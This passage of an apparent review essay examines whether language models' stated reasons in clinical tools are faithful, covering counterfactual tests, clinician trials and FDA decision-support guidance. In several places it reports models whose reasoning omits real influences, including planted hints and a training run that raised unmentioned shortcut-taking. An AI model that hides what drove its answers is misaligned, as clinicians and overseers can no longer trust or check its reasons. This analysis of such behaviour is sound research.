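A second kind of test changes the stated reason and checks whether the answer changes too. Suppose a model recommends the antibiotic clarithromycin for a bacterial throat infection and explains that the patient is allergic to penicillin, the usual treatment. We change "allergic to penicillin" in the notes to "no known allergies". Models can give different answers to an identical question, so we ask ten times with each version. If the model recommends clarithromycin nine times with the allergy and once without it, the allergy clearly mattered. If it recommends clarithromycin nine times with each version, it was probably going to do so anyway.

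The test can mislead when the notes contain the same information twice. Suppose they also record a severe reaction to amoxicillin, which is a type of penicillin. If we delete only the words "allergic to penicillin", a model that takes allergies into account should still avoid penicillin. The answer stays the same even though the explanation was faithful.

Afolabi and colleagues asked each model to quote the part of the question behind each step of its reasoning, then blanked out the quotations one at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. This suggests many steps were unnecessary, but some of the blanked-out facts may have been like the allergy, with other clues in the text leading the model to the same answer.

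In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) partly avoided this problem by checking the reasoning as well as the answer. They edited exam questions by reversing the severity of an illness, negating a finding or changing the patient's age or sex. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", the model Llama 3.1 8B chose acetazolamide again, and its reasoning still discussed acute mountain sickness.

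The unchanged answer proves little here, because two clinicians who reviewed a sample of the edited questions found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Reasoning about the wrong form of the illness is harder to excuse. Across the 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read, 72.9% of the edits left the answer unchanged and went unmentioned in the reasoning. A model might take account of a new fact without repeating it, but the figure was similar, at 74.3%, when another language model judged the reasoning by its meaning. However, the 11 models were all fairly small, and most were already old when the study was done.

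### Changing the reasoning

Researchers can also edit the chain of thought and let the model continue from the edited version. Xu and colleagues cut chains short, deleted or reordered steps, and replaced decisive words. These edits should have lowered accuracy if the answers depended on the reasoning, but accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points in 11 of the 14 models they tested. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't generally make the answers more accurate either.

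Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes what did drive the answer. A decorative explanation can still help a doctor check a diagnosis, just as a textbook can.

These tests have weaknesses. Barez and colleagues point out that an edited chain of thought may be unlike anything the model would write, so a changed answer could be a reaction to strange text. An unchanged answer may mean that the model had several routes to the same conclusion. Evidence also suggests that models need the written steps to reach an answer on difficult tasks, in which case the text is part of the computation. The steps may matter little for multiple-choice exam questions, because a model can often recall the answer. They might matter more for reasoning about a patient with a long and contradictory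 record, which these studies did not test.

### Are correct answers explained less faithfully than wrong ones?

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, argue that a correct medical answer often comes with a less faithful explanation than a wrong one. If so, a doctor could not even treat a tool's good record as a reason to believe its explanations. They gave 150 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, to six models, two of them specialised in medicine. They used three measures:

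- The *Explanation Stability Index* shows how similar in meaning the model's reasoning is when it answers the same question ten times.
- The *Causal Faithfulness Score* tests the clinical concepts that the model cites as key factors, usually five. The researchers remove each concept from the question in turn and ask again. The score is the share of removals that change the answer.
- The *Perturbation Stability Score* shows how often the answer survives when another model rewords the question without changing its content.

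The models differed widely on the first and third measures. From one run to the next, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning varied the most (a similarity of 0.66, where 1 is identical) and GPT-4o-mini's the least (0.89). MedGemma kept its answer in 90% of rewordings and OpenBioLLM in 49%.

The study's main claim is based on the Causal Faithfulness Score. The reported overall average is 23.3%, although the study's figures for the six models average 25%. Correct answers scored 21.2% and wrong answers 39.8%. Wrong answers scored higher in every model, but for OpenBioLLM the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

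| Model | Runs giving the usual answer | Score, all answers | Score, correct answers | Score, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 25% | 23% | 35% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 83% | 28% | 20% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 92% | 33% | 30% | 52% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91% | 13% | 9% | 41% |
| MedGemma-27B | 96% | 23% | 21% | 36% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 73% | 28% | 25% | 32% |

I would not accept the claim on this evidence, because the score has no control for chance.

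 A model that wavers between two answers will sometimes switch when researchers remove a concept, and it would sometimes have switched if they had removed nothing. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives answer $i$, then two runs on the identical question agree with probability

$$\sum_i p_i^2 \le \max_i p_i$$

so they agree no more often than the model gives its usual answer. OpenBioLLM gave its usual answer in 73% of runs. Two of its runs should therefore disagree at least 27% of the time with no change to the question, and its score was 28%. This assumes that the edited questions ran with the same degree of randomness as the repeated ones, which the study does not specify. Chance cannot explain everything, since on the same assumption it would give MedGemma a score of at most about 8%, well below the actual 23%.

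Chance would also tend to produce the gap between correct and wrong answers. A model's answers are less consistent on questions that are hard for it, and more of those answers are wrong, so wrong answers would score higher even if removing a concept had no effect. In the study, scores were lower on questions that a model answered more consistently (a correlation of −0.466), as one would expect if chance played a large part.

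Repeated information also lowers the score. An easy question often contains several clues to the diagnosis, so a model that used all of them would still answer correctly without one, and would score zero even if its explanation was faithful. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that leftover clues can distort the score, but they still interpret low scores on correct answers as a sign of shortcuts.

The study's worked example, about a newborn with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect, adds to the doubt. GPT-4o-mini cited five concepts, and the researchers count three of them as causal, including "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism". The model inferred both from the case, and neither term appears in the case as printed, so it is hard to see what the researchers could have removed from the description or why the answer changed.

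The study also warns against treating agreement between models as a reason to trust them. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. However, runs of the same model shared only 3% to 14% of their cited concepts, so much of the difference between models may come from wording or from which of several good reasons a model happens to list.

The remaining, narrower finding is that a model can cite a concept as a reason for a correct answer it would have given without that concept. To show that models explain correct answers less faithfully, researchers would need to repeat the unaltered questions as a control and remove related clues together.

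### Evidence that stated reasons are informative

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case. Suppose a model diagnoses a patient with heart disease and its explanation stresses the patient's age. Someone who reads the explanation should be better at predicting the model's answer for a younger patient with the same symptoms.

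The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most came from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer, as well as income and staff turnover. Five other models acted as readers. They saw a model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, once without the explanation and once with it. The result is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

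$$\text{gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions. If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain would be 9/30, or 30%.

Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. Accuracy rose by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The result also held when readers saw the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users. The researchers also checked the effect of randomness in one model's answers. For that model, Qwen3-32B, randomness would have limited even a perfect reader to a gain of 77.8%, but the measured gain was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

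This is good evidence that stated reasons contain real information about a model's behaviour, but the model's own account adds less than the headline result suggests. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain of roughly a third fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take this difference as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which may be right, but most of the gain came from having any competent explanation of the answer.

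Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations were also "highly misleading", meaning that all five readers made the wrong prediction after seeing them. For breast cancer, explanations were 1.83 times as likely to be highly misleading when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. The main tests covered only yes-or-no questions about short lists of facts, which are much simpler than a full medical record.

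These results are compatible with the hint experiments. An explanation may correctly describe how a model weighs age and chest pain, which helps with predictions about similar patients, and still omit a sentence in the referral letter that changed the model's answer. Training can make such omissions more common. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that acted directly on the model's written reasoning. In that run, mentions of shortcuts fell, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

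### Model-written reasons in a chart or denial letter

A clinician can check the claims that a model-written paragraph in a chart makes about the patient. If it cites a raised white cell count and a cloudy patch on the X-ray, she can look at both and decide whether they support pneumonia. If she then adopts the argument, it can serve as her own statement of reasons, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. An entry that reads "the AI suggested pneumonia because of the white cell count" is much harder to justify. It is safer to write "the AI suggested pneumonia and cited the white cell count", because this records only what appeared on the screen.

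The final answer is the text most likely to end up in a chart, but it may leave out influences that the preceding reasoning mentions. Young searched both for keywords connected with the planted hints and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. A keyword search is crude, and a word can appear in reasoning that rejects the hint, but the gap is large and all 12 models showed it. Keeping only the final answer could therefore lose the only visible sign of the influence. Asking the model months later why it gave that answer would not recover it, because the model would produce a new justification.

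A patient's challenge to a denial letter could rest entirely on a reason the letter omits. Suppose an insurer gives a language model Frances Walter's notes and the prediction of 16.6 days, then asks whether to keep paying for her care. The model recommends stopping and drafts a letter about her recovery that never mentions the prediction. A reviewer could check every sentence against the notes without discovering what led to the recommendation. To find out, the reviewer would need to run the same model on the same notes several times with the prediction and several times without it. If the model usually recommends stopping with the prediction but not without it, the letter has left out a reason that mattered.

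## Do explanations help clinicians catch wrong suggestions?

Clinicians usually can't rerun a model with one input changed, as researchers can. They have to make a decision about a patient with the suggestion and perhaps an explanation. The main practical argument for explanations is that they help clinicians accept good suggestions and reject bad ones. To test this, researchers need to compare clinicians who see a suggestion and its explanation with clinicians who see the suggestion alone. If the comparison group has no AI, any improvement might come from the suggestion rather than the explanation.

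Researchers also need to analyse the cases with wrong suggestions separately. Suppose a model is right in 80 cases out of 100, and clinicians follow 80% of its right suggestions and 40% of its wrong ones. If they always find the correct answer after rejecting a wrong suggestion, they get 64 + 12 = 76 cases right. If an explanation only makes the model more persuasive, they might follow 90% of the right suggestions and 50% of the wrong ones, and get 72 + 10 = 82 cases right. Their accuracy rises by six percentage points, but they catch two fewer of the model's 20 mistakes. The explanation has increased their automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

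### Heat maps and a deliberately biased model

The best-known test of the claim is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023). They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They diagnosed two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions, and about half of the participants also saw heat maps. The predictions came from a reasonably accurate model for three of the six patients, and for the other three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example by making it rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

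Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heat maps recovered only about 2.3 of the lost points, which was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the heat maps may have helped somewhat, but they clearly didn't recover the full loss.

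Unfaithful heat maps can't easily explain this result, because the maps showed the problem. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps for the age-biased model highlighted signs of old age such as low bone density, well outside the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Sarah Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The clinicians may also have attributed the odd highlighting to imprecision, which would be reasonable because the hottest point on a heat map often misses the abnormality even when the model is right.

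### GPT-4's reasoning and 101 radiologists

Written reasoning might work better than a heat map, since a doctor can read it and disagree with it. The strongest evidence for this comes from Spitzer and colleagues, who had radiologists diagnose twenty patients with or without help from GPT-4. The cases came from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the radiologists had to type their own diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

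Participants who saw a chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who had no AI. A plain diagnosis added 5.0 points and a ranked list of five diagnoses added 2.5, but either gain could have been due to chance. Accuracy was 7.2 points higher with the chain of thought than with the plain diagnosis, which is the comparison that tests the explanation. The plausible range for that difference was 0.3 to 14.2 points, so it was only just significant.

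Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to identify and correct GPT-4's errors. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the headline figures, partly because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It got 16 of the 20 cases right with a chain of thought and 15 with a plain diagnosis. Since radiologists followed about 90% of its correct diagnoses, the one extra correct case could by itself account for up to about 4.5 points of the 7.2-point difference.

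The researchers checked for this by looking only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with a chain of thought, 89.6% with a plain diagnosis and 95.8% with the ranked list, and the chain of thought had no significant effect. But this check discards the cases where the format could have made the most difference. A separate analysis included all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct. The chain of thought still had an advantage, but its advantage over the plain diagnosis fell just short of significance when the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics.

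The table's figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 have a more serious problem. For the ranked list, they include only agreement with the first diagnosis.

| What the radiologist saw | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
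| Five ranked diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's chain of thought followed 30.4% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 25.0% for those who saw a plain diagnosis and 30.6% for those who saw a ranked list. So there is no sign that the reasoning made errors easier to catch than a plain diagnosis did. The chain of thought's overall advantage over the plain diagnosis seems to have arisen because GPT-4 gave better answers and radiologists were more willing to accept correct ones.

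The radiologists also don't seem to have examined the model's reasoning closely. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis by faulty reasoning, they agreed with it 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than when the reasoning was sound. They may have recognised the right diagnosis themselves and ignored the explanation. That would be good for the patient, but it would mean they didn't use the explanation to judge the suggestion.

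The figures for the ranked list are worrying because doctors write such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases. In three of those, the correct diagnosis was second on the list, but most radiologists still chose the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking about what might be missing. But these percentages are based on few cases, and GPT-4 didn't make the same mistakes in every format.

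A radiologist in the experiment could also have beaten her group's average by copying every answer from GPT-4, because the model alone scored higher than any of the groups. When a model is more accurate than its users, an explanation can raise their accuracy just by discouraging them from overruling it, as in the example of the 100 cases. That may be useful, but it is a different benefit from helping them catch errors.

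### Trials on skin lesions, brain scans and insulin

Other trials have found smaller effects, even with explanations that doctors helped to design. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) introduces a model that detects the features dermatologists use to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The model names each feature it finds, such as grey patterns or thick branching lines, and outlines it on the image.

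The clinicians in this trial averaged 66.2% accuracy without AI, 72.3% when they saw the model's diagnosis, and 73.2% when they also saw its explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. However, with explanations, clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% and their trust in the model by about 18%. They also agreed with the model slightly more often. When the model was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%, though this may be due to chance.

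Many of the same researchers then ran another trial with a revised model, reported in Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. The 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the model's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with an explanation. This 2.8-point gain was statistically significant, but each dermatologist assessed 16 images, so it amounts to less than half an extra correct diagnosis per person. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. In a subgroup of 25 whose eye movements the researchers tracked, the gain was not significant.

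Explanations helped in the later trial but not the earlier one. The researchers point out that the later model was more accurate, and that participants only had to make a diagnosis, whereas those in the earlier trial also had to rate their confidence and trust. The later trial also showed only the model's highest-confidence explanation instead of everything it had detected, which may well have mattered. Ud Din and colleagues describe a breast cancer study of 28 clinicians in which adding explanation beyond the simplest version made diagnoses less accurate. Practice may also have contributed to the improvement in the later trial, because the dermatologists saw the same images first without explanations and then with them.

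The same review includes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map added, so almost all the benefit came from the prediction. When the explanation led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time. The review counts this study among the 23 of 34 that reported a positive effect on decisions because accuracy with the heat map was higher than unaided accuracy, so its total overstates what explanations add to a suggestion.

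*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients. Their doses differed from those recommended by a panel of specialists by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 when they saw the model's suggested dose and 0.89 when they also saw an explanation. The improvement from 1.01 to 0.89 was not significant. The explanations listed the inputs that had most influenced the suggested dose. The researchers had constrained them to agree with medical knowledge, which made them more plausible but not necessarily more faithful.

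For ten cases, the researchers then secretly replaced the explanations with nonsense by shuffling which input had which effect. The clinicians' benefit from the AI shrank and in some cases became a loss. So clinicians respond to the content of an explanation, and a bad one can make a useful suggestion less helpful. The size of the harm is hard to judge because the measure of benefit combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, which should fall when an explanation is nonsensical.

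This seems to conflict with the radiologists' 94% agreement when GPT-4's reasoning was faulty. The results may differ because the shuffled explanations contradicted basic medical knowledge, while GPT-4's errors came in fluent prose that ended in a diagnosis the radiologists could recognise as correct. None of these trials compared the two kinds of error directly.

### Checking a claim and being persuaded by it

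An explanation can help a clinician catch an error if it contains a claim she can check, and if finding that claim false would make her doubt the suggestion. Suppose a model suggests pneumonia for a breathless patient and cites a temperature of 39°C. The doctor sees 37°C in the chart, realises something is wrong and starts again. A heat map seldom gives her this opportunity because it only marks a region.

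An explanation can also mislead a doctor when its claims are true. Suppose it correctly cites a cough and a shadow on the X-ray but omits the patient's swollen calf, which suggests that a blood clot may have travelled to the lungs. The doctor checks both claims, finds them correct and becomes more confident in the wrong diagnosis. To catch the error, she would have to look for other evidence, which the explanation gave her no reason to do.

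Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, use the term "white box paradox" for cases where a persuasive explanation of wrong advice creates unwarranted trust. They showed ten Italian clinicians predictions about whether patients with COVID-19 needed to be in hospital, with three kinds of explanation. Each clinician saw five correct predictions and five wrong ones, and on average they agreed with 86% of the ten. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones.

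This figure doesn't prove that explanations were to blame, because no group saw the predictions without them. Clinicians also saw the correct predictions first, which may have built trust. A "wrong" prediction was one that differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, so a clinician could sometimes reasonably agree with it.

Explanations can also change what clinicians think is important about a patient. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) asked 39 nurses and physicians to rank the five findings that most suggested a patient was about to deteriorate. Participants could revise their rankings after each explanation. All three types of explanation influenced the rankings and increased trust in the model, and feature attributions had the strongest effects.

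It is unclear whether the new rankings were better. The model had classed all five invented patients as high-risk, an expert had confirmed that they looked high-risk, and the study did not test how clinicians responded to wrong predictions. The feature attributions were also calculated by comparing each patient with median values from 100 earlier patient records. As with the denial score, a different comparison group might have led the nurses and physicians to focus on different findings.

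Better heat maps may not solve the problem. Ud Din and colleagues mention an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heat maps, with or without numerical details, did not make them less likely to rely on wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so a faulty method, like those that failed the randomisation tests, can't explain the result.

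Explanations that make clinicians compare alternatives look more promising. In one study in the review, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and brought their trust closer to the model's actual reliability. The evidence against a diagnosis could have included the swollen calf. In another study, 16 clinicians saw similar earlier cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Of the six studies that explicitly tested safety, only these two found a benefit. Two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

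The evidence for such designs is still limited. Studies of ten or 16 people can't show how a method would work across a hospital. The largest study of counterfactual explanations had 118 participants, but they were not medical experts. An explanation can also present only the contrary evidence that someone has recorded. If nobody examined the patient's legs, it will include no evidence from the calf, either for or against the suggestion.

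### Experience and time pressure

The trials had conflicting results on whether explanations help experienced clinicians more than inexperienced ones. In the insulin study, explanations improved the accuracy of clinicians with one to three years' experience but made little difference to more senior clinicians. In the 2024 melanoma trial, Chanda and colleagues found that explanations most helped the clinicians who were most involved in dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification, while those who rarely practised it lost accuracy. The 2025 trial, which measured experience in years, showed no relationship between experience and benefit. Among Spitzer's radiologists, the pattern was broadly similar across levels of experience.

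The disagreement may arise partly because explanations affect junior and senior doctors differently. A junior doctor can learn things from a good explanation that a senior already knows, but the same lack of knowledge may keep her from recognising a bad one. The insulin results fit this idea, because the junior clinicians were also the most vulnerable to the shuffled explanations, but there were only four of them, so the evidence is weak.

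The effect of time pressure is even less certain, because Spitzer and colleagues set no maximum time per case. GPT-4's chains of thought averaged 189 words, against 63 for the plain output, and a radiologist with a long queue of scans might not read them. When the researchers adjusted for decision time and for the length of the outputs and answers, the advantage of the chain of thought over no AI fell from 12.2 points to 4.6, but we can infer little from this about radiologists who have to hurry.

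Eye tracking can roughly measure how much attention clinicians give to explanations. In the 2025 melanoma trial, Chanda and colleagues counted how often dermatologists' eyes paused on the screen. Their eyes paused two or three more times per image when explanations were shown, for about 0.3 seconds each time, adding roughly a second of looking. They had already seen each image once, so they may have spent less time on it and more on the explanation. With explanations, they averaged 22.7 pauses in cases where they disagreed with the model and 16.7 where they agreed.

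In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) had doctors in a simulated intensive care unit prescribe the next hour of sepsis treatment, with AI recommendations that were sometimes unsafe. Ud Din and colleagues report that the doctors paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. If clinicians mainly scrutinise suggestions they already doubt, explanations will do little to help them catch mistakes that seem reasonable.

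Only four of the 51 studies in the review took place in real or nearly real clinical work, and their results conflict. One reported significantly better diagnoses of narrowed neck arteries across three centres. In another, 45 emergency doctors working their normal shifts received a model's readings of chest X-rays for COVID-19 pneumonia, along with heat maps. The model was highly accurate, but the doctors did not change their diagnoses.

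## What do US regulators require clinicians to be told?

Since 2016, the United States has had a law that relies on the idea that clinicians catch more of a model's mistakes when they see its reasons, though trials give this idea only mixed support. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include much of the software that helps to diagnose or treat patients. Developers often have to give the FDA evidence about a device before they can sell it. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some software from the definition of a device, but only if health professionals can independently review the basis of its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on them.

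So developers can choose whether to explain their tools. A developer that explains its tool well enough can sell it without FDA review, and one that can't or won't can go through FDA's process for devices. If the developer takes the exemption, the clinician takes over FDA's job of catching bad recommendations.

This condition for exemption applies only to clinical suggestions. The same Act separately exempts administrative software, such as software that determines eligibility for health benefits, without requiring an explanation. The prediction of Frances Walter's nursing-home stay therefore probably falls outside FDA's control.

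### The four criteria

Under section 520(o)(1)(E), software escapes regulation only if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. FDA issued this guidance on 6 January and replaced it on 29 January with a slightly corrected version. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows developers which products FDA intends to pursue. The table's examples come from the guidance, and software in the middle column must still meet the other three criteria.

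| Criterion | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | Uses a radiologist's written report | Highlights abnormalities on a scan |
| Displays, analyses or prints medical information | Uses one blood glucose result from a laboratory | Uses readings from a glucose sensor every 30 minutes |
| Supports or provides recommendations to a health professional | Gives a doctor a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient |
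| Enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently | Lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient matches the guidelines | Suggests follow-up after a mammogram without showing which facts mattered most |

The first criterion excludes any tool that reads scans from the exemption, however well its output is explained. A product that read scans as GPT-4 did in the radiologists' experiment would be a device whether it gave a diagnosis alone or with a chain of thought. Better heat maps wouldn't exempt a tool either. The criterion also excludes some tools that use only a patient's record. For example, FDA treats hourly heart-rate readings as a pattern, so software that analyses them for signs of deterioration is a device.

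### What clinicians should be able to see

To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide the following:

- **Purpose:** what the tool is for, which professionals should use it and for which patients.
- **Inputs:** what medical information it needs, why that information is relevant, how to obtain it and how good it has to be.
- **Logic:** a plain-language summary of the general method, such as a guideline, an expert panel, a statistical model or AI.
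- **Data:** enough about the data behind the tool for clinicians to judge whether it represents their own patients.
- **Validation:** the results of clinical studies, including any groups of patients for whom the tool's performance is untested or highly variable.
- **The individual patient:** relevant facts about the patient, and a warning about unknowns such as missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs.

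Developers may use another approach if it also enables an independent review. FDA does not accept complexity or trade secrecy as a reason to leave out the background, but it also warns against overloading clinicians and advises putting the information that matters most to the decision first. Some developers may need to test whether clinicians can use what they provide.

The kidney-failure tool in the table shows what FDA has in mind. It uses the patient's diagnosis, test results and demographic details to list treatment options from practice guidelines. The clinician can see which guidelines it applies, how the patient's details match the criteria for each option, and whether any expected data were missing from the record. She also has the time and training to read the guidelines herself.

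The mammogram tool's developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and describes its purpose, users and outputs. The tool still doesn't meet the requirements because clinicians aren't told what it takes from the patient's record or the radiologist's report, whether the developer tested it on independent data, how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity, or which key variables influenced its recommendations.

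### What changed from 2022

The 2026 guidance replaced a 2022 version that had annoyed many developers. According to the law firm Covington, critics of the earlier version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote. FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the new guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Covington considers the revision a helpful clarification but not a fundamental change.

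The most useful change for developers is to how FDA treats tools that give a single recommendation. In 2022 FDA interpreted the third criterion to require a list of options, even where only one made clinical sense. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against a tool that gives one recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. One of FDA's examples is a tool that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

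FDA has not changed its interpretation of the law, so such a tool is still legally a device and the agency could later enforce the rules. Covington points out that the guidance also doesn't explain how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. This could be a problem when the software has misunderstood the case, because it may then be wrong about the alternatives too. However, the way radiologists used GPT-4's ranked lists suggests that a list was never a strong safeguard.

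The other main change is the criterion FDA uses to exclude software for time-critical decisions. In 2022 it used the third, although the statute doesn't mention time. It now uses the fourth, reasoning that someone who has to act immediately is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The correction on 29 January removed leftover references to time-critical decisions from two pages.

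The practical result is much the same. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was a device before and still is. A tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from ordinary record entries may avoid enforcement, but one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours will not. FDA still hasn't said how it will treat tools that fall between those two. The new reasoning makes more sense, though, because an explanation can't help a doctor who has no time to read it, however good it is.

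### Does the basis of a recommendation include how the model reached it?

FDA mostly recommends system documentation. A developer could write up the software's purpose, inputs, logic, data and validation results once and give every user the same document. But FDA also says that it helps clinicians to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, and it criticises the mammogram tool for not revealing the key variables. Both sound like requests for a model explanation, but the guidance includes no test of whether such an explanation is faithful.

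Whether faithfulness matters depends on what "basis" means. It could mean whatever produced the recommendation, or it could mean the evidence that supports it. For the kidney-failure tool these are the same, because the software applies the guidelines that the clinician reads. They were also the same for MYCIN, which printed the rules it applied.

The difference is important for neural networks. Suppose a network trained on hospital records recommends a blood thinner, and the software displays a guideline that supports the drug for patients like this one. The doctor can check the guideline and the patient's details and decide that the drug is right, but she still doesn't know whether the network relied on those details or on something irrelevant, such as the patient's ward. This may not matter if she makes up her own mind from the evidence, which is the statute's aim. But the mammogram example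 suggests that FDA sometimes also wants clinicians to know what influenced the output.

A neural network that uses a few familiar inputs could probably meet the fourth criterion. FDA lists AI among the methods a developer may describe, and one of the examples it accepts is a tool that analyses the age and daily steps of patients with chronic lung disease. The tool compares each patient with similar people in its database and warns about days with missing data. A network could do the same and add a list of Shapley values to show the key variables. The list might satisfy FDA even though, as with the denial score, a different comparison patient could produce a different list. An interpretable model would be a safer choice.

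This documentation is harder to provide for language models. A company that builds a medical tool on another company's model may not know what was in the training data, so it can't tell clinicians whether that data represents their patients. A list of inputs is also not very informative if the tool reads the whole record. However, a language model can quote the relevant findings and link to a guideline, which gives the clinician something to check. FDA's examples of tools that may avoid enforcement include one that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, which language models can do.

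A language model could therefore plausibly qualify if "the basis" means the supporting evidence, provided that its developer can document the tool properly. Qualifying would be much harder if the term means the process that produced the answer, since tests show that the reasons models give often leave out real influences. FDA has not settled which meaning applies. Covington describes the guidance as silent on AI, which is nearly true, and notes that it does not explain how FDA will treat chatbots for clinicians.

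### The health-records rule and its repeal

Until recently, the most detailed federal list of what clinicians should be able to learn about a predictive tool came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). ONC runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary (Mintz, *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), but few developers can ignore it, because certified software supports care in more than 96% of hospitals, according to HHS (2023).

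ONC's January 2024 rule, HTI-1, added requirements for "predictive decision support interventions". DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes that the definition covers tools that learn relationships from training data, whatever their risk. Mondaq's *ONC final rule on health data technology and interoperability focuses on AI* suggests that the definition would probably also cover language models that support decisions, if the developer of the certified software supplies them.

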